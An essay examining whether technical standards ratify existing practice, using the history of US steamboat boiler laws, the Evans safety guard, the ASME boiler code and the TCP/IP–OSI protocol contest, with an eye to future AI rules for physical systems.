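# How technical standards form around working practice, and what this means for AI rules for physical systems

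## What a technical standard is, and the claim that standards follow practice

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out how people should make, test or manage something. Standards fix the dimensions of a shipping container, the thread on a bolt, the pressure test for a boiler and the format computers use to send each other data. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or a contract requires it, but the sociologists Timmermans and Epstein (2010) observed in *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* that firms can rarely ignore one.

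According to one view, technical standards follow practice. Some engineers, insurers or firms find a way of working that keeps boilers from bursting or networks running, others copy it, and a standards body then writes it down. Whether this view is right matters now because governments want safety requirements for AI in robots, cars, aircraft and power grids, where working practice is young and in places hardly exists. If standards nearly always record what people already do well, it matters a good deal who is developing that practice now.

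### Standard, code and regulation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) keep a common vocabulary, ISO/IEC (2004), which they have since reviewed and confirmed. The usual definition of a standard, which the Croatian standards body reprints in HZN's *Standard*, requires that people reach the text by consensus, that a recognised body approve it, and that it give rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A note recommends that standards rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". In the older vocabulary, ISO (1976), those words were part of the definition, so a document without that basis was not a standard.

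A regulation is a binding rule from a public authority, which can punish a breach. Engineers often use "code" for a set of standards on one subject, written in mandatory language, that a city or state can enact as law in full, such as a building code. But a "code of practice" can be purely voluntary, and the United States has a federal "standard" for child car seats that is law. Because the names can mislead, one has to know who wrote a document and who can enforce it to tell what it is.

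Standards and regulations can both contain design requirements and performance requirements. A design requirement prescribes the method. For example, it might say how many millimetres thick a boiler plate must be. A performance requirement sets the result and leaves the method open. It might say that the boiler must hold some multiple of its working pressure. A committee can hardly prescribe a method that nobody has worked out, but it can quite easily require a result that nobody has yet achieved.

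### Who writes standards, and how consensus drafting works

ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and most countries have a national body such as the British Standards Institution. Professional associations such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and industry groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) also publish standards. Most of these organisations are private and non-profit, and most participants come from industry.

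In ISO, a working group of experts writes a first draft and the parent committee comments on it. According to Standards Norway's course material, the committee can go through several drafts until its members agree on the technical content. Consensus here means that no important group keeps up a substantial objection, which requires more than a bare majority but less than unanimity. All national members then vote on the draft over about three months. Under ISO's published rules, it passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members (the countries that have signed up to work on it) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. For example, if a committee has 30 participating members and 60 countries vote, the draft needs yes votes from at least 20 participating members and fails if 16 or more countries vote no.

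The process is less open than the voting rules suggest. In *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, pointed out that membership costs money, drafts are usually not public, and a finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds to read. The people with the right expertise mostly work for the firms that will have to comply. A committee's approval is therefore weak evidence by itself that a practice works, because some members may be vouching for their own products.

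Standards bodies also publish documents that rank below a full standard. In their literature review, *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation*, Ho and O'Sullivan (2015) explain that ISO reserves full international standards for the most mature subjects, where agreement is wide, and issues technical specifications and similar documents for subjects that are still developing. A document's type is therefore a rough clue to how much experience it was based on.

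### Three routes to legal force

A voluntary standard can become binding when a statute or regulation incorporates it by reference, which means the law names the document and requires people to comply with it, without reproducing its text. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration often does this with standards from the American National Standards Institute. The reference usually points to a particular edition, so if the committee revises the standard, firms remain bound to the older text until the regulator updates the law.

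The European Union uses a softer method. Its legislators write general "essential requirements" for a class of products, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to supply the detail. If the Commission accepts the resulting standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker may use another method, but must then produce its own evidence that the method satisfies the law. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, Tartaro's doctoral thesis, describes this as a kind of authorisation, in which the public authority accepts technical means that it did not write. *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards* judges that the system especially suits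 old technologies and industries. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it matters for the EU's AI Act, which relies on the same system.

Courts and insurers are the remaining route by which standards gain force. When a machine injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the maker took reasonable care, and it can use a published standard to judge this. Compliance can protect a company against liability, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, but it is not conclusive. In medical malpractice trials, for instance, courts commonly hear expert witnesses on what a reasonable doctor would have done. Insurers can refuse cover, or charge more for it, when equipment does not meet a standard, and a factory owner who needs insurance may be affected by this sooner than by any statute.

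These routes can apply to the same standard at once or at different times. An insurer may require compliance with a standard for years before any legislature refers to it. When dating a case, it helps to distinguish when the practice was first used, when the standard was published, and when the standard gained legal force.

### Before, during and after

Researchers classify standards by when they appear in the life of a technology. The scheme goes back to Mostafa Hashem Sherif, an AT&T engineer, whose article *A framework for standardization in telecommunications and information technology* (2001) dealt with when to standardise and in how much detail. In a later talk, *Standards' Dynamics Through An Innovation Lens*, Egyedi and Sherif (2008) placed three kinds of standard along an S-shaped curve of performance against time, in which a new technology improves slowly at first, then quickly,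 then levels off.

Anticipatory standards are written before the products or methods they describe are in use. Bluetooth is an example. A headset from one firm cannot connect to a telephone from another until both firms have agreed on a common radio link, so somebody had to write the specification early. The risk, as Ho and O'Sullivan report from Sherif's work, is that drafters who do not yet know what the market needs will fill the document with irrelevant detail.

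On the steep part of the curve, standards and products develop together. Egyedi and Sherif call these standards "enabling" in their slides, and others call them "participatory". The usual example is V.90, the specification for the 56-kilobit-per-second dial-up modems that households used for internet access in the late 1990s. Makers were improving and selling fast modems while the committee worked, and each side learned from the other.

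Responsive standards come near the top, once a product has sold with some success. In early nineteenth-century Britain, for example, engineering works cut bolt threads to their own patterns, and a few of these patterns spread to other firms. Joseph Whitworth, a toolmaker, collected bolts from workshops around the country, measured them, and proposed a uniform thread close to the average. Companies across Britain adopted it from 1841. Whitworth's exact measurements may have been new, but he based them on existing practice. "Ratifying standard" is the better name for this kind, because the drafters approve something that already works.

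These categories overlap. Ho and O'Sullivan describe GSM, the digital mobile telephone system, as a mixture because its drafters fixed a platform for future growth in advance and then revised the details with feedback from the market. Ethernet, the standard for wired office networks, appeared as a draft in 1983 and as a standard in 1985, and according to IEEE's *OpenStand in action* its committee has kept revising it since as needs changed. An old standard can therefore contain a clause that anticipates the market, so it makes more sense to classify editions, and sometimes single requirements, than whole standards.

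Egyedi, cited by Ho and O'Sullivan, found that before computing became important, most standards reduced variety among products already on sale. In the 1980s the formal standards bodies turned towards writing standards early. Byrne and Golder, in *The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, describe the hope at the time that a standard ahead of the technology would act as a "change agent" and guide the market. So some of the people who run standards bodies have acted on the view that standards can lead practice rather than follow it.

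### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim under test is that successful infrastructure standards mostly ratify credible practice rather than inventing it. Each of the claim's main terms needs defining.

Existing practice is a way of building, testing or operating something that at least one organisation already uses in real work. This excludes laboratory demonstrations and pilots that their owners would not trust with paying customers. Credible practice must also be used by more than one organisation and have a record of results that an outsider can check. For example, if a firm has run ten plants by its own safety-valve rule without an explosion, the rule is existing practice. It becomes credible practice if two competitors adopt it and an insurer who inspects all three firms can compare their accidents with everyone else's. Some cases fall in between, such as a firm that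 publishes a summary of its results but not the data. The honest course is then to say which part of the test the practice fails.

"Successful" is harder to define. *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, one participant's account of standards work in computing, notes that an apparent market failure may be a success for participants who only wanted to slow a rival down. A usable test therefore can't depend on the committee's motives. A standard succeeds if the organisations it addresses, including ones that did not help draft it, use it in ordinary work. For a safety standard, the accident record must also give no reason to think it useless. The test does not depend on when the committee wrote the standard, because that would make the claim that successful standards follow practice true by definition.

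A standard ratifies a practice if its central requirement is more or less what people already do. It is an invention if no organisation met that requirement in real work before drafting began. Committees nearly always add something, such as a common test or a single set of dimensions, but these additions do not make a standard an invention. The relevant date is that of the first draft because drafting takes years and firms build to drafts, so by publication plenty of practice may exist only because of the standard.

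Several findings would count against the claim:

- A number of standards in wide and lasting use whose central requirements no one had met when drafting began. One such case would not be enough, since the claim allows exceptions.
- Standards that succeeded on the strength of existing practice that was never credible: one firm's method, say, with no record that an outsider could check.
- Failed standards that ratified credible practice as often as the successful ones did. The claim might then be literally true, but it would have nothing to do with success.

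Legislators sometimes pass a technology-forcing rule, which sets a requirement that industry cannot yet meet in order to make it develop the means. If engineers then find a method and a committee writes it down, the standard has followed practice. But without the law, the practice would have developed later or not at all. Such a case supports the claim that standards follow practice, but it is also strong evidence against using that claim to argue that lawmakers should stay out.

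People often confuse the claim that standards follow practice with the claim that they should. Counting past standards cannot establish the second claim, because waiting has drawbacks too. Countries that waited to standardize television ended up with several incompatible transmission systems. The advice to wait is also weaker for products that must work together. Two telephones have to share a radio link before either is much use, whereas a boiler can be safe or unsafe on its own.

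It also does not follow that regulation should wait until an industry has matured, since a law can set a result, or require firms to report accidents, without prescribing any method. There is some evidence that existing rules can help. Ortt and Egyedi, in *Do Pre-Existing Standards and Regulations Hamper or Stimulate the Development and Diffusion...*, studied fifty products from 1850 onward, each radically new in its day. Where an industry already had standards and regulations, the time from a product's first sale to large-scale production was significantly shorter, though the time from invention to first sale was not. Text messaging, for example, could use a signalling channel that an earlier telephone standard had defined. The finding counts against the assumption that rules mainly get in the way, but these were general rules that predated the product, so it is not evidence that writing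 special rules early speeds things up. The study also counts standards and regulations together.

Cases from steam boilers to machine learning in aircraft can test the claim that standards follow practice, but they cannot show what percentage of standards do, because they are a selection and the older ones are well known partly because they turned out well.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every case.

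1. What was in use before? The answer should name the practice and the organisations that used it, with dates, and should separate real work from trials. "The industry had experience" is not an answer.
2. Who vouched for it? An insurer with money at stake or an independent inspector carries more weight than the firm that sells the product. For a practice to be credible, somebody outside that firm must have been able to look at the results.
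3. What did the standard or law add? It may have added very little beyond a uniform text, or it may have brought in a requirement that nobody had met. Legal force belongs under this heading too, as does any system of inspection.
4. What happened next? Here the evidence is adoption, accidents and later revisions. A fall in accidents after a standard appears does not show that the standard caused it, especially if the best firms had been improving for years beforehand, so the trend before publication matters as much as the trend after.

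## Steam boilers in the United States, 1838 to 1919

In the United States, laws on steam boilers came long before a general standard, even though the boiler is the usual example of a standard that records what good engineers already did. Congress passed its first safety rules for steamboat boilers in 1838 and much stricter ones in 1852. Those laws did not cover factory boilers, and engineers published a general code for them only in 1915. The federal government did most of the vouching for boiler safety on the rivers, and an insurance company did most of it on land.

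### Why boilers burst

Builders of steamboats for the Mississippi and Ohio used high-pressure steam because the boats needed light engines that could push against a strong current. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, puts the working pressure on these boats at 50 to 125 pounds per square inch in the early years and more than 200 by the mid-1850s. Eastern boats on calmer water ran at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch.

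*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical western boiler as a cylinder of quarter-inch wrought iron, 32 feet long and 42 inches across. Two flues, the pipes that carry hot gas from the fire, ran through the water inside it. The pull around the shell, per square inch of iron, equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. At a pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, that is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or about 9,200 pounds, and at 200 it is 16,800. Sound wrought iron breaks at around 50,000 pounds per square inch, but a seam with a single row of rivets has only a little over half that strength. A flawless boiler therefore had roughly a threefold margin at 110 pounds and less than a twofold margin at 200. Many boilers had flaws. Some makers used poor iron with a false quality stamp, and some shells were so thin that they visibly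 flexed as the engine's valves opened and closed.

Low water was the other common danger. Only about an inch of water covered the flues, and the main engine drove the pump that fed the boiler. When a boat stopped at a landing, the crew kept the fire going so they could leave quickly, but the engine and pump stopped. The water boiled down until the flues were dry, and the iron grew red hot and weak. The great majority of explosions happened at or near docks.

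Engineers knew that low water was linked to boiler explosions, but not why. Some thought the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. Others blamed electricity, or thought cold water hitting hot iron flashed into more steam than any valve could release.

The remedies of the time helped little. A safety valve opens when the steam pressure is enough to lift a weight, so it does nothing about iron that overheats at ordinary pressure. Engineers could also defeat it by adding weight, and many did. They had some reason to, because a boat without spare power in a fast current could hit the rocks or another boat and drown its passengers. Since 1823, France had required factory boilers to have a plate of lead and tin alloy over a hole, which would melt at a chosen temperature and let the steam out. On a river, a melted plate left the boat adrift until the boiler cooled and someone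 fitted a new plate.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed between 40 and 60 people, depending on the account. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury Secretary paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians usually call this the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the work, which ended with a report in 1836.

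Bache's team watched through a glass window as water boiled in a small test boiler, and blew up other boilers in a quarry outside the city. They showed that water in a boiler does not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that a boiler can burst without any sudden jump in pressure, even with plenty of water in it. When they injected water into hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, though under one popular theory it should have risen.

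They also tested the French alloy and found that it did not melt all at once under steam pressure. The parts that melted first squeezed out through the hole, leaving a stiff, lead-rich residue that held the steam in. In some trials the plate gave way only above the temperature at which the whole alloy should have been liquid. Bache concluded that the alloy had to sit in a closed tube, where the heat could reach it but the pressure could not.

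Congress drew on these findings, but few people who ran boilers saw them. The report had a print run of 500 copies, apart from its serial publication in the Institute's journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a report containing long extracts from it, and Langlois and colleagues regard that year as the turning point in popular understanding.

### The acts of 1838 and 1852

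In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety act soon afterwards. Local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to inspect each boiler twice a year, but the act gave them no criteria. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was the inspector's only income from the work. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. The act also made an explosion *prima facie* evidence of negligence, so the owner had to prove he had taken care. But steamboat owners often had too little money to be worth suing, and few victims went to court.

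The act of 1852 set up a proper inspection service under the Treasury. Its inspectors could order changes at any time and license engineers and pilots. Western shipowners supported the reform, partly because the government would now pay for inspections. They also got the clause on negligence removed. Congress had invited practical engineers from the western rivers to help rewrite the law, and some became inspectors under it.

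The technical rules of 1852 had mixed origins, so it makes sense to take them one at a time.

*Feed water.* The act required an adequate supply of water to the boiler, which was already the practice on better-equipped boats. A bill of 1832 would have banned raising steam at a landing without an adequate supply, but it failed, and few boats then had the means to comply. By 1852 many boats had a "doctor", a pump that ran independently of the main engine and so kept working at the dock.

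Every year an inspector had to pressure-test the boiler by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during the test without exploding. French inspectors already tested boilers this way, and a committee in Philadelphia had recommended it in 1824, using the proof-testing of gun barrels as its model. But inspections under the 1838 act had been mainly visual, so the test was new on the Mississippi.

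One safety valve had to be kept in a locked case so that the engineer could not weight it down. This was also a French precaution, and the Philadelphia committee had recommended it.

Congress also set a ceiling on working pressure, which Langlois and colleagues give as 110 pounds per square inch and Bernhardt as 150. The difference may not have mattered much in practice, because boats usually ran at 175 to 200, and inspectors were content if they could hold them to 170.

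### The Evans guard

The ninth section of the act, on the French alloy, was the only place where Congress relied more on a laboratory result than on engineers' practice. The section required the alloy to be protected from steam pressure, as Bache had advised. The act named no product, but Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, already had a patent on a device that met the requirement, and the Treasury Department promoted his device.

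The Evans safety guard was a sealed metal tube that ran down into the boiler and rested on a flue. Solid alloy in the bottom of the tube gripped a weighted spindle. If the flue overheated, the alloy melted, the spindle came free, and the weight opened a valve that made a loud noise. The engineer could then deal with the problem and reset the spindle, and the alloy would harden around it again. Because the alloy stayed in the tube, he could reuse the guard many times.

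Evans had been selling guards since about 1840, so they were existing practice in the narrow sense. Some captains liked them. Thomas Haldeman, who had seen the *Knoxville* blow up beside him in New Orleans in 1850, said he would stand over boilers fitted with a guard and defy anybody to burst them. But the engineers who ran the boilers mostly called the guards a nuisance or a humbug, and Evans argued with them in the newspapers about whether the alloy stayed reliable after repeated melting. The guard did not meet the definition of credible practice used for these cases, because the people with the most experience of it disputed its record.

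Evans kept the recipe for his alloy secret, and early in 1854 the Treasury set James Booth, a chemist at the Philadelphia Mint, to work on one of its own. Evans died later that year. His widow offered to supply the alloy, but the Treasury stayed with Booth, partly to save money. He took about a year to draw up a table matching mixtures to pressures. The table stopped at 110 pounds, and Booth planned to use plain plugs for anything higher. Bernhardt thinks the engineers may often have been right about false alarms, because an alloy made for 110 pounds will melt too early on a boat running at 170. When inspectors tried the high-pressure alloys on the steamboat *Reindeer* in 1856, the metal melted too late, at least 10 to 15 degrees Fahrenheit above the intended temperature.

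By then Booth had shipped hundreds of pieces to the river ports. Orders stopped, and engineers kept fastening the guards down so they could not go off. One New Orleans inspector revoked twelve licences in a year, mostly for tampering with guards or safety valves, and in 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer in federal court. These efforts failed, and by the early 1860s the inspectors, many of them former engineers, had quietly stopped requiring the guard.

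Engineers also resented the rule because the patent seemed to give one family a monopoly. Evans's widow complained to the Treasury that she had lost $2,000 because inspectors were letting boats leave without the alloy. Booth published a pamphlet of alternative designs in 1855, but it came too late to change many minds.

The guard failed because the government began pushing it onto hundreds of boats before anyone had shown that it worked at the pressures they actually used. Its laboratory origin is not enough to explain the failure, since Bache was right about the defect in the alloy and the idea of an alarm triggered by heat was sound.

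### How much the laws did

Langlois and colleagues tried to measure the effect of both acts. They took yearly counts of explosions and deaths on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 from a dissertation by Denault, which had corrected the older lists. They divided these counts by person-miles, the total distance travelled by passengers and crew. Travel grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to nearly 2,800 million in 1860, so raw counts would make the later boats look much more dangerous than they were.

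The yearly explosion rates average about 4.4 per 100 million person-miles for 1825–29 and 0.8 for 1848–52, so the rate had fallen by about four-fifths before the act of 1852 took effect. It averaged 0.87 in the eight years before the act and 0.23 in the eight years after. Deaths per 100 million person-miles fell from 9.6 to 2.8 between the same two periods.

To separate the law's effect from the trend, the economists regressed the logarithm of each rate on time, the average age of the fleet, the average number of people aboard, and a variable equal to one from 1853 onward. The coefficient on the 1853 variable was −1.05 for explosions and −1.76 for deaths, both significant at the 1 per cent level. This means the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower, and the death rate about 83 per cent lower, than the other variables would predict. The same test for the act of 1838 found no significant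 effect.

They also tested other dates for the break. Breaks placed in 1854 and 1856 were significant, though less strongly than the one in 1852, while those placed in 1848 and 1850 were not. One would expect this pattern if something had really changed around 1852. The fall was also significant in a model designed for counts.

They also tested whether the whole relationship differed before and after the law. They report a statistic of 5.31 against a threshold of 2.71, but their printed sum seems to contain a sign error. Recalculating from their figures gives about 3.9, still over the threshold. However, the later period includes only nine years, so I would not put much weight on this test.

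To estimate what would have happened without the act, the economists projected the earlier trend forward. The projection gives 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles for 1853, when the actual rate was 0.22, and 0.37 for 1860, when the actual rate was also 0.22. The gap narrows over time, which suggests that the act brought forward improvements that would have happened anyway. Even so, having them earlier would have saved lives in the 1850s.

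A variable that switches on in 1853 also picks up the effects of other changes at about that time. Independent pumps, clearer glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads all spread just before the act, and boats were passing from large groups of part-owners to single owners, who had more reason to supervise their crews. The economists suggest that federal research may have mattered more than regulation, but their model has no variable for research, so it cannot test this. Bernhardt reads Denault's dissertation as showing that the inspection service had no provable effect on deaths and injuries. This reading is hard to reconcile with a paper that Denault co-wrote a year later, using his own data.

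I think the act of 1852 probably reduced explosions, most likely because of its annual pressure test. The act of 1838 probably had no effect on them. Both were federal safety laws for the same boats, so the difference must come from what they required and who checked compliance.

### A comparison with software

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on safety, used this history to warn her own field in an essay from the early 1990s, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She argues that engines improved faster than boilers, much as computer hardware had improved faster than the methods for writing reliable software. In both cases, engineers added safety devices without understanding why accidents happened, and people blamed the operators.

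One of Leveson's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Earlier machines of its type had hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevent an overdose whatever the computer does. The designers removed them and relied on software checks. After the machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, the company put hardware protection back. Leveson advises keeping designs simple and keeping proven safeguards until there is good evidence that the replacement is as safe. She also wanted standards to set general criteria for acceptable methods rather than prescribe particular ones, partly because firms that profit from a technique may push for its inclusion. The Evans patent is a fair example of that risk.

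Leveson's argument that safety needs a scientific foundation is less convincing for boilers than it first appears. By her own account, nobody understood what happened inside a steam boiler until well after 1850. Yet the explosion rate on the western rivers fell by four-fifths between the late 1820s and 1852, while theories of the cause were still confused. Mechanics contributed a good deal to this fall by building better pumps and stronger boilers. A field can apparently get much safer by trial and error, provided that failures are visible and people can copy what works. Leveson accepts that trial and error works but thinks it is too slow, and she may well be right about software that controls a power station.

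### Hartford, Brockton and the Massachusetts rules

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers on land. Explosions there continued for decades, with 159 in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following ten years. Leveson gives 383 deaths from boiler explosions in the United States in 1905, compared with 14 in Britain, where enforcement of high standards had begun earlier.

In the United States, an insurer did much of the early work on boiler standards. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected and tested the boilers it covered. It had a direct reason to do this well because it paid when a boiler burst. It also inspected boilers for many owners, so it could compare methods as no single factory could. *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Brennan's history of the body that now oversees boiler inspection, dates Hartford's written specifications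 to 1888. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications.

This is close to the ideal case of a ratifying standard. An insurer with money at stake wrote the specifications after more than twenty years of inspections, and the boiler makers then adopted its text. But the specifications were voluntary, and customers could still buy cheap boilers that didn't meet them.

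On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The chief engineer had started the old boiler, built in 1890, while the newer one was shut down for cleaning. It shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Accounts of the number injured range from 117 to 150, perhaps because some people with minor injuries went home without reporting them.

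Investigators found a crack in a lap seam, where two overlapping plates are riveted together. The overlap keeps the shell from being a true circle, so the plate bends a little at the seam each time the pressure rises and falls. A crack can grow there for years, hidden by the other plate. The boiler had passed an inspection in December. A factory official said the engineer took his orders on pressure from Hartford, and a Hartford manager said nobody could have found the defect. The district attorney brought no charges.

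The best private practice of the day had not prevented the disaster. Hartford's methods were credible by any reasonable test, but they missed the danger in a type of seam that thousands of boilers shared. Relying on existing practice has this weakness because a record of results covers only failures that have already happened often enough for someone to notice.

Massachusetts acted only after another shoe factory boiler exploded, in Lynn in December 1906, reportedly killing one person. The governor demanded action the next month, and in 1907 the state passed a law on the operation and inspection of boilers. A Board of Boiler Rules wrote the technical requirements, which filled three pages in their first version. Accounts differ on whether the governor formed the board before the law passed or the law created it. Both may be partly right, if the law provided for a board and the governor appointed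 its members. Manufacturers objected to what they called needless government interference, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) helped persuade them.

### The ASME code and the National Board

ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write a code that every state could use. Brennan lists its members by role: an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer, two boiler manufacturers, a mechanical engineer and the chairman, John A. Stevens. The list includes no state inspector and nobody who ran boilers for a living. After the Evans guard, one might have expected an operator on the committee. The 1914 edition of the committee's rules for building stationary boilers and setting their working pressures came out in 1915.

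The committee could draw on established practice. Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and makers had introduced butt joints, which kept the shell round by joining the plates edge to edge under a covering strap. The makers already had a common specification, and Massachusetts had enforced rules for several years. The dates do not establish how much of Hartford's wording survived into the code, and a committee with two boiler makers on it may have preferred methods its members already used. But the order of events is fairly clear. An insurer first worked out the practice, manufacturers adopted it, a state made rules binding after a disaster, and the engineers' society then wrote a national text.

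The code had no enforcers of its own. Each state with a boiler law had its own inspectors and required its own stamp on each boiler, so a maker who sold across the country had to satisfy all of them. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, said he had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps.

In 1919 state inspection officials founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to deal with this. Its aim was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". It commissioned inspectors, and manufacturers registered each boiler with it for a fee of 25 cents to $3, depending on size. By 1924 it had 338 commissioned inspectors and 75 registered manufacturers, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

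## The rival network protocols TCP/IP and OSI

The engineers who wrote the 1915 boiler code had decades of experience with boilers to draw on, but computer networks were less than ten years old in 1977, when ISO set up a committee to write a complete set of standards for them, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Governments on both sides of the Atlantic backed it. In the same years, a small group of researchers funded by the US Defense Department wrote a rival set, TCP/IP, and ran their own networks on it. TCP/IP had won by the mid-1990s, and people often cite OSI as a warning against writing standards before they have been tried in use. The history only partly supports that warning, and GSM, the European mobile telephone standard, is evidence against it.

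### What a protocol does

A network protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data between two computers. It specifies, for example, how a message begins, how the sender detects that part of it was lost, and what each computer does next. If one computer sends a file in pieces and waits for a receipt after each piece, but the other sends a single receipt at the end, the first will wait for a receipt that never comes, although neither machine is faulty. Both computers need the same protocol, so its value to a user depends largely on how many other people use it.

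Engineers usually divide the work of a network into layers. OSI has seven, with the physical medium, such as copper cable, at layer 1, the transport of data at layer 4 and applications such as e-mail at layer 7. A glossary in the *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), a purchasing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that each layer serves the one above it by exchanging messages with the same layer on the other machine. The rules for that exchange are the layer's protocol. The division lets a firm replace its cables without rewriting its e-mail program. TCP/IP has looser layers. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets of data from one network to the next, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts them back in order and has any missing ones sent again.

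### Two groups of drafters

The ARPANET, which the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, opened in 1969, was the first network to send data in packets. Engineers soon disagreed about how such networks should work. Telephone companies and IBM wanted "virtual circuits", in which the network sets up a connection before any data moves, as a telephone exchange does. Louis Pouzin, who ran a French research network called Cyclades, preferred "datagrams", packets that travel separately and are put back in order by the computers at each end.

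In 1975 an international group of researchers, including Pouzin and the American Vint Cerf, offered a datagram protocol to the CCITT, the standards body of the telephone administrations. The historian Andrew Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013), reports that the CCITT rejected it as too risky and untested, and a year later published its own standard for virtual circuits. The CCITT appeared to be insisting that standards follow practice, but the protocol it rejected was a close relative of those that now run the Internet. The objection may have been both fair and convenient for the CCITT's members, who had telephone businesses to protect.

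Cerf left the group and went to work at ARPA with Robert Kahn. The two had published a design for what became TCP/IP in 1974, drawing on Pouzin's datagrams. TCP/IP began as a design on paper, so it did more than record existing practice. According to the National Academies, it then went through several major revisions, largely because of what researchers learned by using it, before the Defense Department adopted it as a standard at the end of the decade. ARPA also paid programmers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. TCP/IP therefore spread partly by order, though working software was available when the order came.

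OSI began with a proposal from the British computer industry, which wanted machines from different makers to work together and customers to be less dependent on IBM and the telephone monopolies. Charles Bachman, an American database expert, chaired the committee that developed it. Delegates from ten countries came to its first full meeting in early 1978. Bachman took the idea of layers partly from a network design that IBM had been selling since 1974, and several delegates had worked on datagrams. But no one was running the protocols that the committee went on to write.

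Bachman doubted from the start that ten competing computer firms, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations could agree on anything soon. They never settled the dispute over virtual circuits, so they put both designs into OSI as options, which made it larger and more complicated. ISO published the seven-layer model in 1983 or 1984, depending on the account. Standards for particular jobs, such as e-mail and file transfer, came out over the following years.

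### The US government orders OSI

Most governments outside the United States opposed the Internet in the 1980s because they saw it as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). The American government wasn't committed to its protocols either. In February 1985 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that the Defense Department adopt OSI's transport protocol alongside TCP at once and eventually use OSI alone. The History of Computer Communications, an online history built on interviews from the period, notes that the council's committee had found few functional differences between the two transport protocols. The committee therefore can't have recommended the change mainly because OSI worked better. When an assistant secretary of defense passed the report on, he commented that his department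 would use international standards as soon as they could meet military needs.

In August 1988 NIST issued the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), which listed the OSI protocols that federal agencies were to specify when buying network products. The rule became compulsory on 15 August 1990. The first version covered e-mail and file transfer over several kinds of network. A second version, from April 1991, added remote terminal access, among other things.

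NIST said one of GOSIP's aims was to encourage commercial OSI products, and wrote in 1991 that such products "are or soon will be available from major vendors". So the government was ordering its agencies to buy some products that vendors were not yet selling, which makes GOSIP a mild case of a technology-forcing rule. Datapro (1991), a market research service, nevertheless called the approach conservative because GOSIP admitted only protocols that had reached the last stages of ISO's drafting process. This confuses progress through drafting with adoption, since a draft that has survived several rounds of comment and voting may still have hardly any users.

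At the time, few people expected the mandate to fail. Datapro thought the mandate was forcing TCP/IP into retirement. Even the Internet's leaders were preparing to accept OSI. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) described how the Internet would integrate the OSI protocols, although Cerf had helped to design TCP/IP.

But the mandate applied to purchases rather than to use. NIST said agencies could buy other network products in addition to the OSI ones "for the indefinite future". Agency heads could also waive the rule if following it would harm their mission or cost too much, provided they told NIST and Congress. An agency could therefore buy OSI software to comply and keep using TCP/IP.

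NIST later appointed a Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel to reconsider the policy. In May 1994 the panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. NIST proposed a revision that September, and the Secretary of Commerce approved it in May 1995. The revision, published in NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), removed the requirement to specify OSI, which had been in force for less than five years. Under it, agencies were to use open, voluntary standards from sources that included ISO and the IETF, the Internet's own standards body.

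### Why OSI lost

Some of the reasons that historians and participants give have to do with OSI's being written ahead of use, and others don't.

The committees were slow. Anyone with an interest could take part, hundreds of engineers came to the meetings, and delegates argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". IBM's representatives were skilled at steering the discussion to suit IBM. Russell thinks OSI's openness was its fatal flaw, because it let in people whose interests could not be reconciled. By 1989 even supporters were losing patience. One of them, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk that year called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

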